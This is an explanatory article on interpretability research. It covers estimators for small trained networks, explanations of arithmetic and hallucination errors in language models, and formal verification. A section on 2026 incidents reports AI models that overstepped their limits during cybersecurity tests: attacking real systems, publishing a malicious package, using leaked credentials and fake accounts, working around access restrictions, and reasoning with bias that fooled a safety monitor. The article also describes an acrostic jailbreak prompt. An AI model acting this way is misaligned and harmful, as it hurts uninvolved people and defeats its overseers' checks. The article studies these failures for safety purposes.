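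For a while, ARC hoped for a stronger result. Sampling's squared error after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over all *N* grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. If this were true, having a finite total might have served as a formal stand-in for "mechanistic". Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this property, which is mathematically precise and easy for AI systems to work with.

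In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture. They checked it with the proof software Lean. The counterexample also makes the main version very likely false. The researchers say it does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle, in which they are only slightly less confident than before. Some sampling methods also have finite totals, so a finite total would not by itself show that an estimator is mechanistic.

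### What training changes

Cumulant propagation drops high-order cumulants because they are small in random networks, but training can make particular ones large. Suppose three neurons each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always equals the product of the other two. Every pair of neurons is independent, so all the covariances are zero. A method that tracks only averages and covariances will treat all three as independent and put the chance that all are +1 at 1/8. The real chance is 1/4, because the third is +1 whenever the first two are.

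Tracking third-order cumulants would fix this example, but a trained network might have a similar relationship among ten neurons. A layer of 256 neurons contains nearly 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> groups of ten, far too many to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore expects that an estimator for trained networks will need advice about which high-order cumulants to track, and that another algorithm will have to update this advice at every step of training. ARC compares the programme to a proof by induction, in which the random networks are part of the base case and the rule for updating the advice would be the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

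One idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured distribution. A good description would compress the weights and capture what training added, and the estimator could treat the rest as random. ARC doubts this works exactly as stated.

The method can already produce estimates for trained networks, but without the same accuracy guarantees. Wu and colleagues used it to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide, adjusting the weights to reduce the estimated difference between them. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. They also cite a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues, who used a version limited to averages and covariances to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. A method designed for roughly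 Gaussian activations can therefore guide training on an easy task, but these experiments don't show that it can beat sampling on the finished network, which is harder.

The closest the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had come to that by November 2025 was partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the output weights. ARC did not expect ordinary cumulant propagation to work even there. Its alternative takes some of the necessary quantities as advice but must still sum an infinite series of combinations of them, which ARC could do efficiently only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. In June 2026, an ARC researcher wrote in an overview of the center's work that there was not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

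### A trained network with ten weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also studied very small trained networks in detail. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One family consists of recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. The numbers are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution.

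The smallest network in the family takes two numbers as input, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, so the second-largest is the smaller of the two. The network has two hidden neurons and ten weights, and it gives the wrong answer on about one in 13,000 inputs.

Its method is easiest to see in an ideal version that ARC built by hand, which never makes a mistake. After this version reads both numbers, one hidden neuron holds ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>0</sub>) and the other holds ReLU(*x*<sub>0</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). Only one of them can be above zero at a time, and that one shows which number is larger.

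The trained network does nearly the same thing with slightly mismatched weights. Let Δ be its score for the second position minus its score for the first. It should be positive when *x*<sub>0</sub> is larger and negative when *x*<sub>1</sub> is larger. ARC showed that

Δ = *a*<sub>0</sub>*x*<sub>0</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub>

where *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> are positive numbers that depend on which hidden neurons are active. If we plot *x*<sub>0</sub> against *x*<sub>1</sub>, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own pair of coefficients. Four wedges lie entirely on one side of the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal, and the network is always right in those.

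The diagonal runs through the other two wedges. There, *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> agree to within about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, but they aren't quite equal. The network therefore switches its answer along a line that is slightly tilted from the diagonal, and it makes mistakes only between the two lines. Near 45 degrees, changing a line's slope by 1/2,048 turns it by half as much, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The two wedges together give a total angle of 1/2,048. Gaussian inputs are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full turn of 2π:

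(1/2,048) ÷ 2π = 1/12,868

The error rate calculated from the weights is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy that closely. The calculation also shows which inputs cause the errors, since the network can only confuse two numbers that differ by less than about 0.05 per cent.

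### Counting the remaining surprise

An explanation can give an accurate estimate and still be incomplete, because it may rely mostly on a long list of checks. ARC therefore uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with a probability of one in 2<sup>*k*</sup> counts as *k* bits of surprise. The total includes the surprise that remains in the network's performance after the explanation, plus the surprise of each fact that the explanation had to look up in the weights.

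For the network with ten weights, the count is as follows:

| Source of surprise | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
| The near-equality of *a*<sub>0</sub> and *a*<sub>1</sub> in two wedges, at 11 bits each | 22 |
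| Performance that the explanation leaves unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Each near-equality adds about 11 bits of surprise, because two unrelated numbers would agree this closely only about once in 2<sup>11</sup> tries, whereas algebra that holds for any weights adds none.

ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that went into the network. Picking the best of 2<sup>40</sup> random settings of the weights, for example, would be 40 bits of optimisation. A network selected that strongly should have about 40 bits' worth of unusual features, so an explanation with 40 bits of surprise accounts for all of them, which ARC calls a full understanding. The comparison is loose in this case because ARC did not measure how much optimisation had taken place. It says that 40 bits is a plausible match, since training probably had to push the coefficients together.

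The same approach would fail on a much deeper network. Checking one wedge at a time works for six wedges, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The checks would soon involve more bits of surprise than the weights contain, and would take longer than sampling.

### Thirty-two weights, then 432

The next network ARC analysed takes three numbers as input, has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC shortened the list of checks by using approximate symmetries, where one part of the network nearly mirrors another. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computing. To rule out a lucky match, the researchers added random noise to the weights many times and tested their method on each altered network. The method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less"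 fully understands this network, but is less sure than with the smaller one. The researchers also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

The third network has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features instead. After rescaling the neurons, ARC found a few that barely depend on the others.

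Neurons 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum of everything before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest. If the weights were exactly 1, 0 and −1, the sequence 2, 3, 1 would give these values:

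| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

At the end, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 2 above the latest number. Neuron 6 shows that it would be only 1 above if the 3 were left out, so the 3 must be the largest number and 2 the next largest. Removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so a network that calculated the maximum with each position left out could find the second-largest number. Neuron 1 extends the pattern by leaving out the number two places before the latest. Following this idea, ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maximums with 22 hidden neurons and is right 99 per cent of the time.

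The analysis fails beyond those five neurons. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, so the researchers could not separate them into small groups. They also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their own version, which has six more neurons. Finally, they treated weights that are only close to 1 or 0 as exactly those values, which introduces errors that grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. The researchers do not account for these errors.

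ARC knows part of the trained network's method but cannot deduce its 95.3 per cent accuracy. The hand-built version is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, while the trained network is wrong on 4.7 per cent, and the explanation does not account for the difference. Sampling is hard to improve on because the network takes so little computation to run. A thousand runs take about 3 million multiplications and typically estimate the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

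The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Nanda and colleagues explained an addition network with about 225,000 weights. That network repeats one regular pattern across hundreds of neurons and is almost always right, so an account of its ideal algorithm comes close to predicting its accuracy. The network with 432 weights is irregular, and its accuracy depends on how its imperfections combine. ARC mentions the work on modular addition as an attempt at full understanding but still considers the field far from fully understanding the networks in AlgZoo.

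ARC invited other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for the 432-weight network that matches sampling, and said it would regard one as a major breakthrough. Keane, one of those who took up the problem, found that the network gets every answer right when all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its errors. Keane also derived formulas for the network's final state but was unsure whether they met ARC's conditions. When ARC launched its contest in June 2026, it still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models", and no published method is known to have met the 432-weight challenge since.

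## Explaining why a network makes the errors it makes

The error test requires the account that explains a network's successes to also show which inputs the network gets wrong and why. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met this test for its ten-weight network by identifying those inputs and tracing the mistakes to a slight mismatch between two coefficients. ARC could not do the same for its 432-weight network.

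Errors matter because they harm users, but they are also good evidence about how a network works. Suppose a language model answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Every sensible theory of how it adds predicts this correct answer, so the answer can't show which theory is right. If the model instead answers 85, a theory that predicted 85 has passed a much harder test, because the model could have given many other wrong answers.

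### Stories, repairs and forecasts

The weakest way to explain an error is to look inside the network after seeing the wrong answer and find something that could have produced it. A large model has millions of features, so a diligent researcher will nearly always find a candidate.

An explanation of an error is stronger when an intervention confirms it. If researchers change the suspected part of the network and the wrong answer becomes right, that part probably had something to do with the failure. They have to be careful about the size of the change, because a large enough change towards the right answer will produce it whatever caused the mistake. Turning a right answer wrong is weaker evidence, because it shows that disrupting the part can cause an error, but the original error may have had a different cause.

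The best support for an explanation of a network's errors comes from predicting a failure before anyone has seen it. We can grade a prediction by how many of the flagged inputs fail, and by how many of all the failures were flagged. For example, someone might predict that the small "exclusive or" network, with inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, will be wrong whenever both inputs are between 0.25 and 0.5. Every flagged input does fail, since both inputs round to 0 while their sum rounds to 1. But the flagged inputs are one sixteenth of all inputs, and the network is wrong on a quarter, so this prediction covers only a quarter of the errors, whereas the tent-shaped description of the network can be used to predict all of them.

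Barez and colleagues report recent calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims in interpretability. A prediction that a network will fail on particular inputs is easy to falsify, because anyone can run the network on those inputs.

Before large language models, some researchers worked out by hand what a neuron in an image classifier responded to, noticed that this was poor evidence for the label the neuron supported, and altered a picture to exploit the flaw. For the car neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to windows above wheels, an obvious test would be a picture with windows above wheels but no car. A picture that fools the classifier shows that the researchers understood something about the neuron, but not how often ordinary photographs cause the same mistake.

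Wang and colleagues similarly guessed that repeating "Mary" would cause GPT-2 to make errors. They knew roughly what kind of input would cause errors, but not which sentences the model would get wrong.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Arithmetic is useful for studying errors because every question has one right answer and researchers can easily generate thousands of questions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights add, subtract, multiply and divide. They focused on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, which handles each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit of text.

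The researchers first looked for the circuit by copying activations between prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then build up the answer. The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of those later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the layer's neurons, were enough for high faithfulness.

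Each of these neurons acts as a partial rule that is active when the numbers fit some pattern, and many raise the scores of answers that go with the pattern. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others depend on only one of the numbers, such as whether it is even. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

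Partial rules can combine to produce an exact answer. As a simplified example, suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron supports answers from 150 to 180, another supports answers ending in 8, and a third supports answers from 140 to 165. Only 158, the right answer, gets support from all three. If the third neuron fails to respond, 158, 168 and 178 are tied, and the model may give any of them. A model that works like this should tend to make mistakes that still satisfy most of the rules.

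To test their account, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one type and asked the model questions it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on questions where the rule applied, and by less on other questions. They also disabled neurons whose rules applied to each question, which reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons from unrelated rules. This is good evidence that the rules produce the right answers.

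They then compared 50 questions the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, which is evidence against the idea that the model failed because too few rules applied. The data favoured the explanation that the neurons applied but gave the right answer too little support, though the difference was slight.

That finding falls short of explaining particular mistakes. A slight difference between two averages isn't enough to predict which questions the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also measured only the support for the right answer, but the model makes a mistake when a wrong answer has more support. And saying that the right answer had too little support is close to repeating that the model got the question wrong.

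The study's design made errors hard to explain. Like many researchers before them, Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit using only questions the model answered correctly, to reduce noise and exclude parts that did not contribute to right answers. The search could therefore miss parts that contribute only to wrong answers.

To predict the model's mistakes, someone would have to list the rules, add up the support they give each possible answer, and check whether the answer with the most support matches the model's wrong answer. They would have to work from the rules' general patterns, because recording the neurons' activations on each question requires running the model.

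### Tracing one answer through a model

Anthropic developed attribution graphs to trace how a language model produces a single output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

The researchers first train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. It reproduces the layers' effects using features (30 million in this case), most of which are inactive on any given prompt. For the prompt under study, the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features miss and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They represent the results as a graph, with features as points and contributions as the lines between them. The full graph is far too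 large to read, so they remove the parts that matter little and group similar features by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Because the graph comes from the replacement model, this is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested it in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model's output became "Sacramento".

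The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show why an attention head attended to one word instead of another. If a model makes an error because a head attended to the wrong word, the graph won't show the cause. Some of the tests are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the way the researchers intervene guarantees certain effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's final output as the most important evidence.

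The graph for 36 + 59 shows two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, using a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

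Both descriptions lead to 95, but they imply different mistakes. Someone who uses the school method and forgets to carry will be exactly 10 too low, and only on sums that need a carry. A model that picks the number with the right last digit nearest to a rough estimate can be 10 too low or 10 too high, on any sum, if the estimate is off by more than 5:

| Sum | Right answer | School method, carry forgotten | Rough estimate 8 too low | Rough estimate 8 too high |
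|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 32 + 54 | 86 | 86 | 76 | 96 |

The real model combines the two routes less neatly than this, but a list of its wrong sums would still help to tell the theories apart. An answer of 85 to the first sum fits both theories, while an answer of 76 to the second fits only the rough-estimate theory.

Lindsey and colleagues instead tested their account by causing a mistake. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some lists of academic references, where the model has to predict a publication year. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model predicts this year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the last digit their account implies, since 9 and 9 make 18. This is strong evidence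 for the account because very few theories would predict that particular wrong year, but it concerns an error the researchers created.

Another graph helps to explain a natural failure. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result, a prompt designed to get round its refusals. When a user asks directly about bombs, features for weapons activate features for harmful requests, and the model refuses. Given the disguised prompt, the model worked out the letters in separate, parallel steps and never combined them internally into the idea of a bomb, so it wrote "bomb" before anything triggered a refusal.

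Oddly, a group of features connected with the letter B in the same graph did not support the output "BOMB". The model almost always gets "BOM" right, but about one time in ten it writes something like "BOMBO" or "BOMH". Lindsey and colleagues think these errors are connected to the lack of support from the B features, which would mean that the graph shows where in the word the model is likely to make a mistake.

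### Why a model invents an answer

Language models sometimes invent answers, which researchers call hallucinations. The tendency begins in the first stage of training, which rewards a model for guessing plausible ways to continue a text. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball, although it does not recognise the name. Later training teaches the model not to guess when answering a user. When they asked it, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could not find a record of him.

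The graphs suggest that this later training works through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when a user asks a question and which unfamiliar names strengthen. When the question is about someone well known, such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them, and the model outputs "basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues checked this by activating the "known answer" features for Batkin. The model stopped declining and named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

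They then examined an error the model makes without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked with Lindsey on this study, it declined to answer. The researchers suspected that the model recognised Karpathy's name and that this was enough to switch off the "can't answer" features, even though the model had not learned the titles of his papers. Several "known answer" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

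A made-up example shows how weak recognition could be enough to make the model answer. Suppose the default push towards declining is 3, and recognition subtracts 5 for Jordan and 3.5 for Karpathy. Both totals are below zero, so the model answers both questions, although it has learned the answer to only one.

This is one of the best explanations of a natural error in a production model, because the researchers found a suspected cause and removed the error by changing it. The explanation is still incomplete. They had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The examples also come from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the method gave them a satisfying explanation.

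If this account is right, the model should invent papers most often for people whose names it recognises but whose work it can't recall in detail, and less often for people whose names it doesn't recognise. Researchers could test this by measuring the "known answer" features for several hundred scientists before the model replies, then predicting which replies will be false. To show that the internal measurement adds anything, these predictions would have to be more accurate than a simple rule based on how famous each scientist is.

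Some researchers look for warning signs inside models without explaining the mechanism behind them. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to detect whether a model took its answer from the text in front of it or from memory. This would be useful when a user supplies a document and the model ignores it. Such a warning could predict errors well and still fail the error test, because it doesn't explain why the model relied on the wrong source.

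### Investigating misbehaviour in 2026

In 2026, researchers had to explain failures more serious than a wrong sum. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which ran without the safeguards used on the released models. The models had to find a secret piece of data on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

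In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most programs and add-ons for Python. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model then used to get into a real security company's database.

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the models appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake, because they kept writing in their reasoning that the internet they could see was simulated. Anthropic came up with this explanation after the failure and based it mostly on what the models had written.

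The researchers then tested this explanation by resampling. They went back to a point in the incident record, edited the evidence available to the model, and ran the model again from there. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on attacking about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed individual results from the incident to copies of the model without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to take the results as signs of a real system.

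Anthropic therefore revised its explanation. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also said that it should not have relied only on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Incidents that look alike can therefore have different causes, and a remedy for one might do little for the other.

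The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident with Mythos 5 during an evaluation in which it deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

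In a separate investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. The model again often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This makes the attacks hard to explain as a sincere mistake about the simulation. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

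Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases outside formal evaluations, in which Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

These investigations established more about causes than reading the models' reasoning could have. But most of the strong evidence came from changing the text the model saw, which doesn't require looking inside it. Anthropic did examine the activations, and found that they "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. Lindsey and colleagues partly explained invented citations in terms of features and circuits, but nobody has yet done the same for the patterns of behaviour called "biased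 reasoning" and "recklessness".

Anthropic also looked for the source of the biased reasoning in training. It examined models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no definitive root cause. Biased reasoning did appear in some records of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It did not become more common as that training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more training tasks designed to improve the model's conduct made biased reasoning rarer, but this doesn't show what originally caused it.

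In one of Anthropic's simulated versions of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from the models' awareness that they are being evaluated. Either explanation would lead to lower rates in a simulation, so more of the same tests won't show which is right. Researchers could tell them apart if they could find and suppress the features that represent being tested. The newer models should then still behave well if better training explains the improvement, but worse if awareness of the evaluation does.

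This work has become a priority at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis was growing. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey regards both as natural questions for interpretability. Models' written reasoning may become less useful for answering them. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

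A false explanation can also weaken safeguards. Anthropic tested an automatic monitor that reads models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

Nobody predicted these failures from the models' internals, and Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal problems this severe. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted scope. The explanation came after the failures and led Anthropic to add such a test, which is how accident investigation usually works in other fields.

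### Errors with no compact cause

Some errors may have no explanation shorter than a list of everything that contributed to them. The arithmetic results suggest this, because when Llama 3 gets a sum wrong, hundreds of neurons have together given the right answer slightly too little support, and no rule is obviously missing. The search for a root cause of biased reasoning also found no single cause. Lillicrap and Kording would expect this of a system that learns most of what it knows from a world full of arbitrary detail.

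Failing to find a compact cause doesn't prove there isn't one. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked messy for years, until someone analysed them with a more suitable mathematical transform. But even if an error does come from many small contributions, an explanation can still be useful.

Suppose 100 neurons each affect the gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's. Each adds 0.2 to the gap on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and they vary independently. The gap then averages 20, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. The model makes a mistake when the gap falls below zero, which is two standard deviations below the average and happens about 2.3 per cent of the time. We therefore know why mistakes happen and how often, even though no single neuron causes any particular mistake.

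We can also tell which questions will produce more errors. Suppose that on one question in ten, the neurons respond only half as strongly, so the average gap is 10. Those questions have an error rate of about 16 per cent and account for roughly 44 per cent of all mistakes, so a user who checked only that tenth of the answers would catch nearly half the errors. Nikankin and colleagues found a difference of this kind between right and wrong answers, but it was too small to be much use as a warning.

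The calculation assumes that the neurons vary independently. If they all rose and fell together, the standard deviation of the gap would be 100 instead of 10, and the model would be wrong 42 per cent of the time. Something would have to be making them move together, and that would be a compact cause worth looking for. So errors that are much more frequent than independent variation would produce suggest that the explanation is missing something. ARC makes a similar argument about averages, where it expects any gap too large to be due to chance to have a cause in the network's structure.

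Some questions about individual failures may have no good answer. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can act differently in the same situation. In one of the four incidents, an internal Anthropic research model identified its target as real and stopped the attack. When the researchers reran the model from points in the same record, it continued the attack in most runs. Anthropic concluded that the good outcome may have been luck. There may therefore be no good explanation for why the model stopped on that occasion, though the way it works could still explain why it usually carried on.

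## Verifying that a network is safe

A claim that a network never behaves harmfully, or does so below a stated rate, needs a precise statement of the harmful behaviour, called a specification, and a set of inputs to which the claim applies.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) expresses the claim that a network never behaves unsafely as a computational problem. A program receives a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. It must answer "no" if any input that meets the input condition produces an unsafe output, and "yes" otherwise. One such input is enough to justify a "no", but a "yes" must hold for every input that meets the condition, and there may be infinitely many.

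The description of the small "exclusive or" network as a tent-shaped function is enough to prove that its output never goes above 1. Nobody has a comparable description of a large network, so people mostly test large networks instead.

### What a clean record is worth

If a network produces harmful outputs at an unknown rate *p*, the chance that *n* tests on randomly drawn inputs find none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*.

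After 10,000 tests without a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day could give 300,000 harmful answers daily. Lowering that limit to one a day would take 3 billion tests without a harmful answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues warn that rare worst-case behaviour will occur when people query models billions of times a day. They also criticise current evaluations for concentrating on which inputs lead to harm. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that got a harmless answer in testing may get a harmful one later.

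The 3/*n* limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. It would pass any number of tests before then. A model that detects when it is being tested could invalidate the limit in the same way.

### Passing intervals through a network

Formal verification covers all the inputs in a set by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. If both inputs to the "exclusive or" network are between 0 and 1, their sum is between 0 and 2, and so is the value of the first hidden neuron. The second neuron subtracts 1 from the sum and replaces negative results with zero, so its value is between 0 and 1. The output is the first value minus twice the second, so it is at least 0 − 2 × 1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

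This proves a bound for infinitely many inputs in a single pass through the network. But the true range is 0 to 1, and the bound is too loose to show that the output never exceeds 1. The upper limit of 2 assumes that the first neuron is at its highest while the second is at its lowest, which can't happen because both depend on the same sum.

Verifiers get tighter limits by tracking formulas as well as ranges, and by splitting the problem into cases. If the second neuron is inactive, the sum *s* is at most 1 and the output equals *s*. If it is active, *s* is at least 1 and the output is *s* − 2(*s* − 1) = 2 − *s*, which is also at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1. But each neuron that could be active or inactive can double the number of cases, so thirty of them can produce more than a billion.

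The limits also loosen with depth. Suppose a layer turns two values *x* and *y* into 0.6*x* + 0.8*y* and 0.8*x* − 0.6*y*. Applying this layer twice gives back *x* and *y*, so if both start between −1 and 1, they are still in that range after 20 layers. The interval calculation gives −1.4 to 1.4 after one layer, −1.96 to 1.96 after two, and about −837 to 837 after 20.

Keeping the formulas would solve the problem in this example, which has no ReLUs. But when a ReLU could be either active or inactive, a verifier that doesn't treat the two cases separately has to enclose the ReLU's bent graph between straight lines. Each enclosure includes some values the neuron can't take, and this slack builds up from layer to layer.

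### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formulas for the limits with case splitting.

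The organisers set problems with networks ranging from about 100 weights to 138 million, though a tool could run out of time on any problem. Most of the networks were far smaller than the largest. For example, two vision transformers had about 70,000 weights each, and a sentence classifier had 4,000.

A network's size also matters less than what the specification covers. A typical specification takes a single image and requires the network's label to stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. A proof applies to that image and its close neighbours, so a different photograph needs a new proof. A specification can cover a wide range of situations more easily when the network has few inputs, like the competition's collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and 13,000 weights.

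Even a correct proof may not hold for the network that people run, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary of a specification can count as a violation on one system and not on another. They fixed the software version to make their decisions reproducible, but that doesn't remove the ambiguity.

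For language models, verification has reached only individual parts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the largest error of sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to rewrite a model's activations as features. The bound covers a continuous set of activations built around a sentence and versions of it with synonyms, whereas researchers normally check an autoencoder's accuracy on sample texts.

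In an early layer of GPT-2, researchers proved that no value rebuilt by an autoencoder was typically off by more than 1. The proven limits on error were much looser in later layers. A direct search for bad inputs also found larger errors there, so the verifier was only partly responsible for the looser limits. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its proven limit by about 90 per cent.

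Their work also shows why accuracy on sample texts isn't enough for safety. In one example, the strongest features for a sentence about culturing a pathogen were about pathogens. After a small change of wording, the strongest features were about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

Ladner and Althoff could not carry a set of inputs through all of GPT-2 because the ranges became too wide to be useful, so they built each layer's set from sampled activations. They hope to link the layers by proving that everything one block can produce falls inside the set verified for the next, but at layer 6 the verified set was about five times too small.

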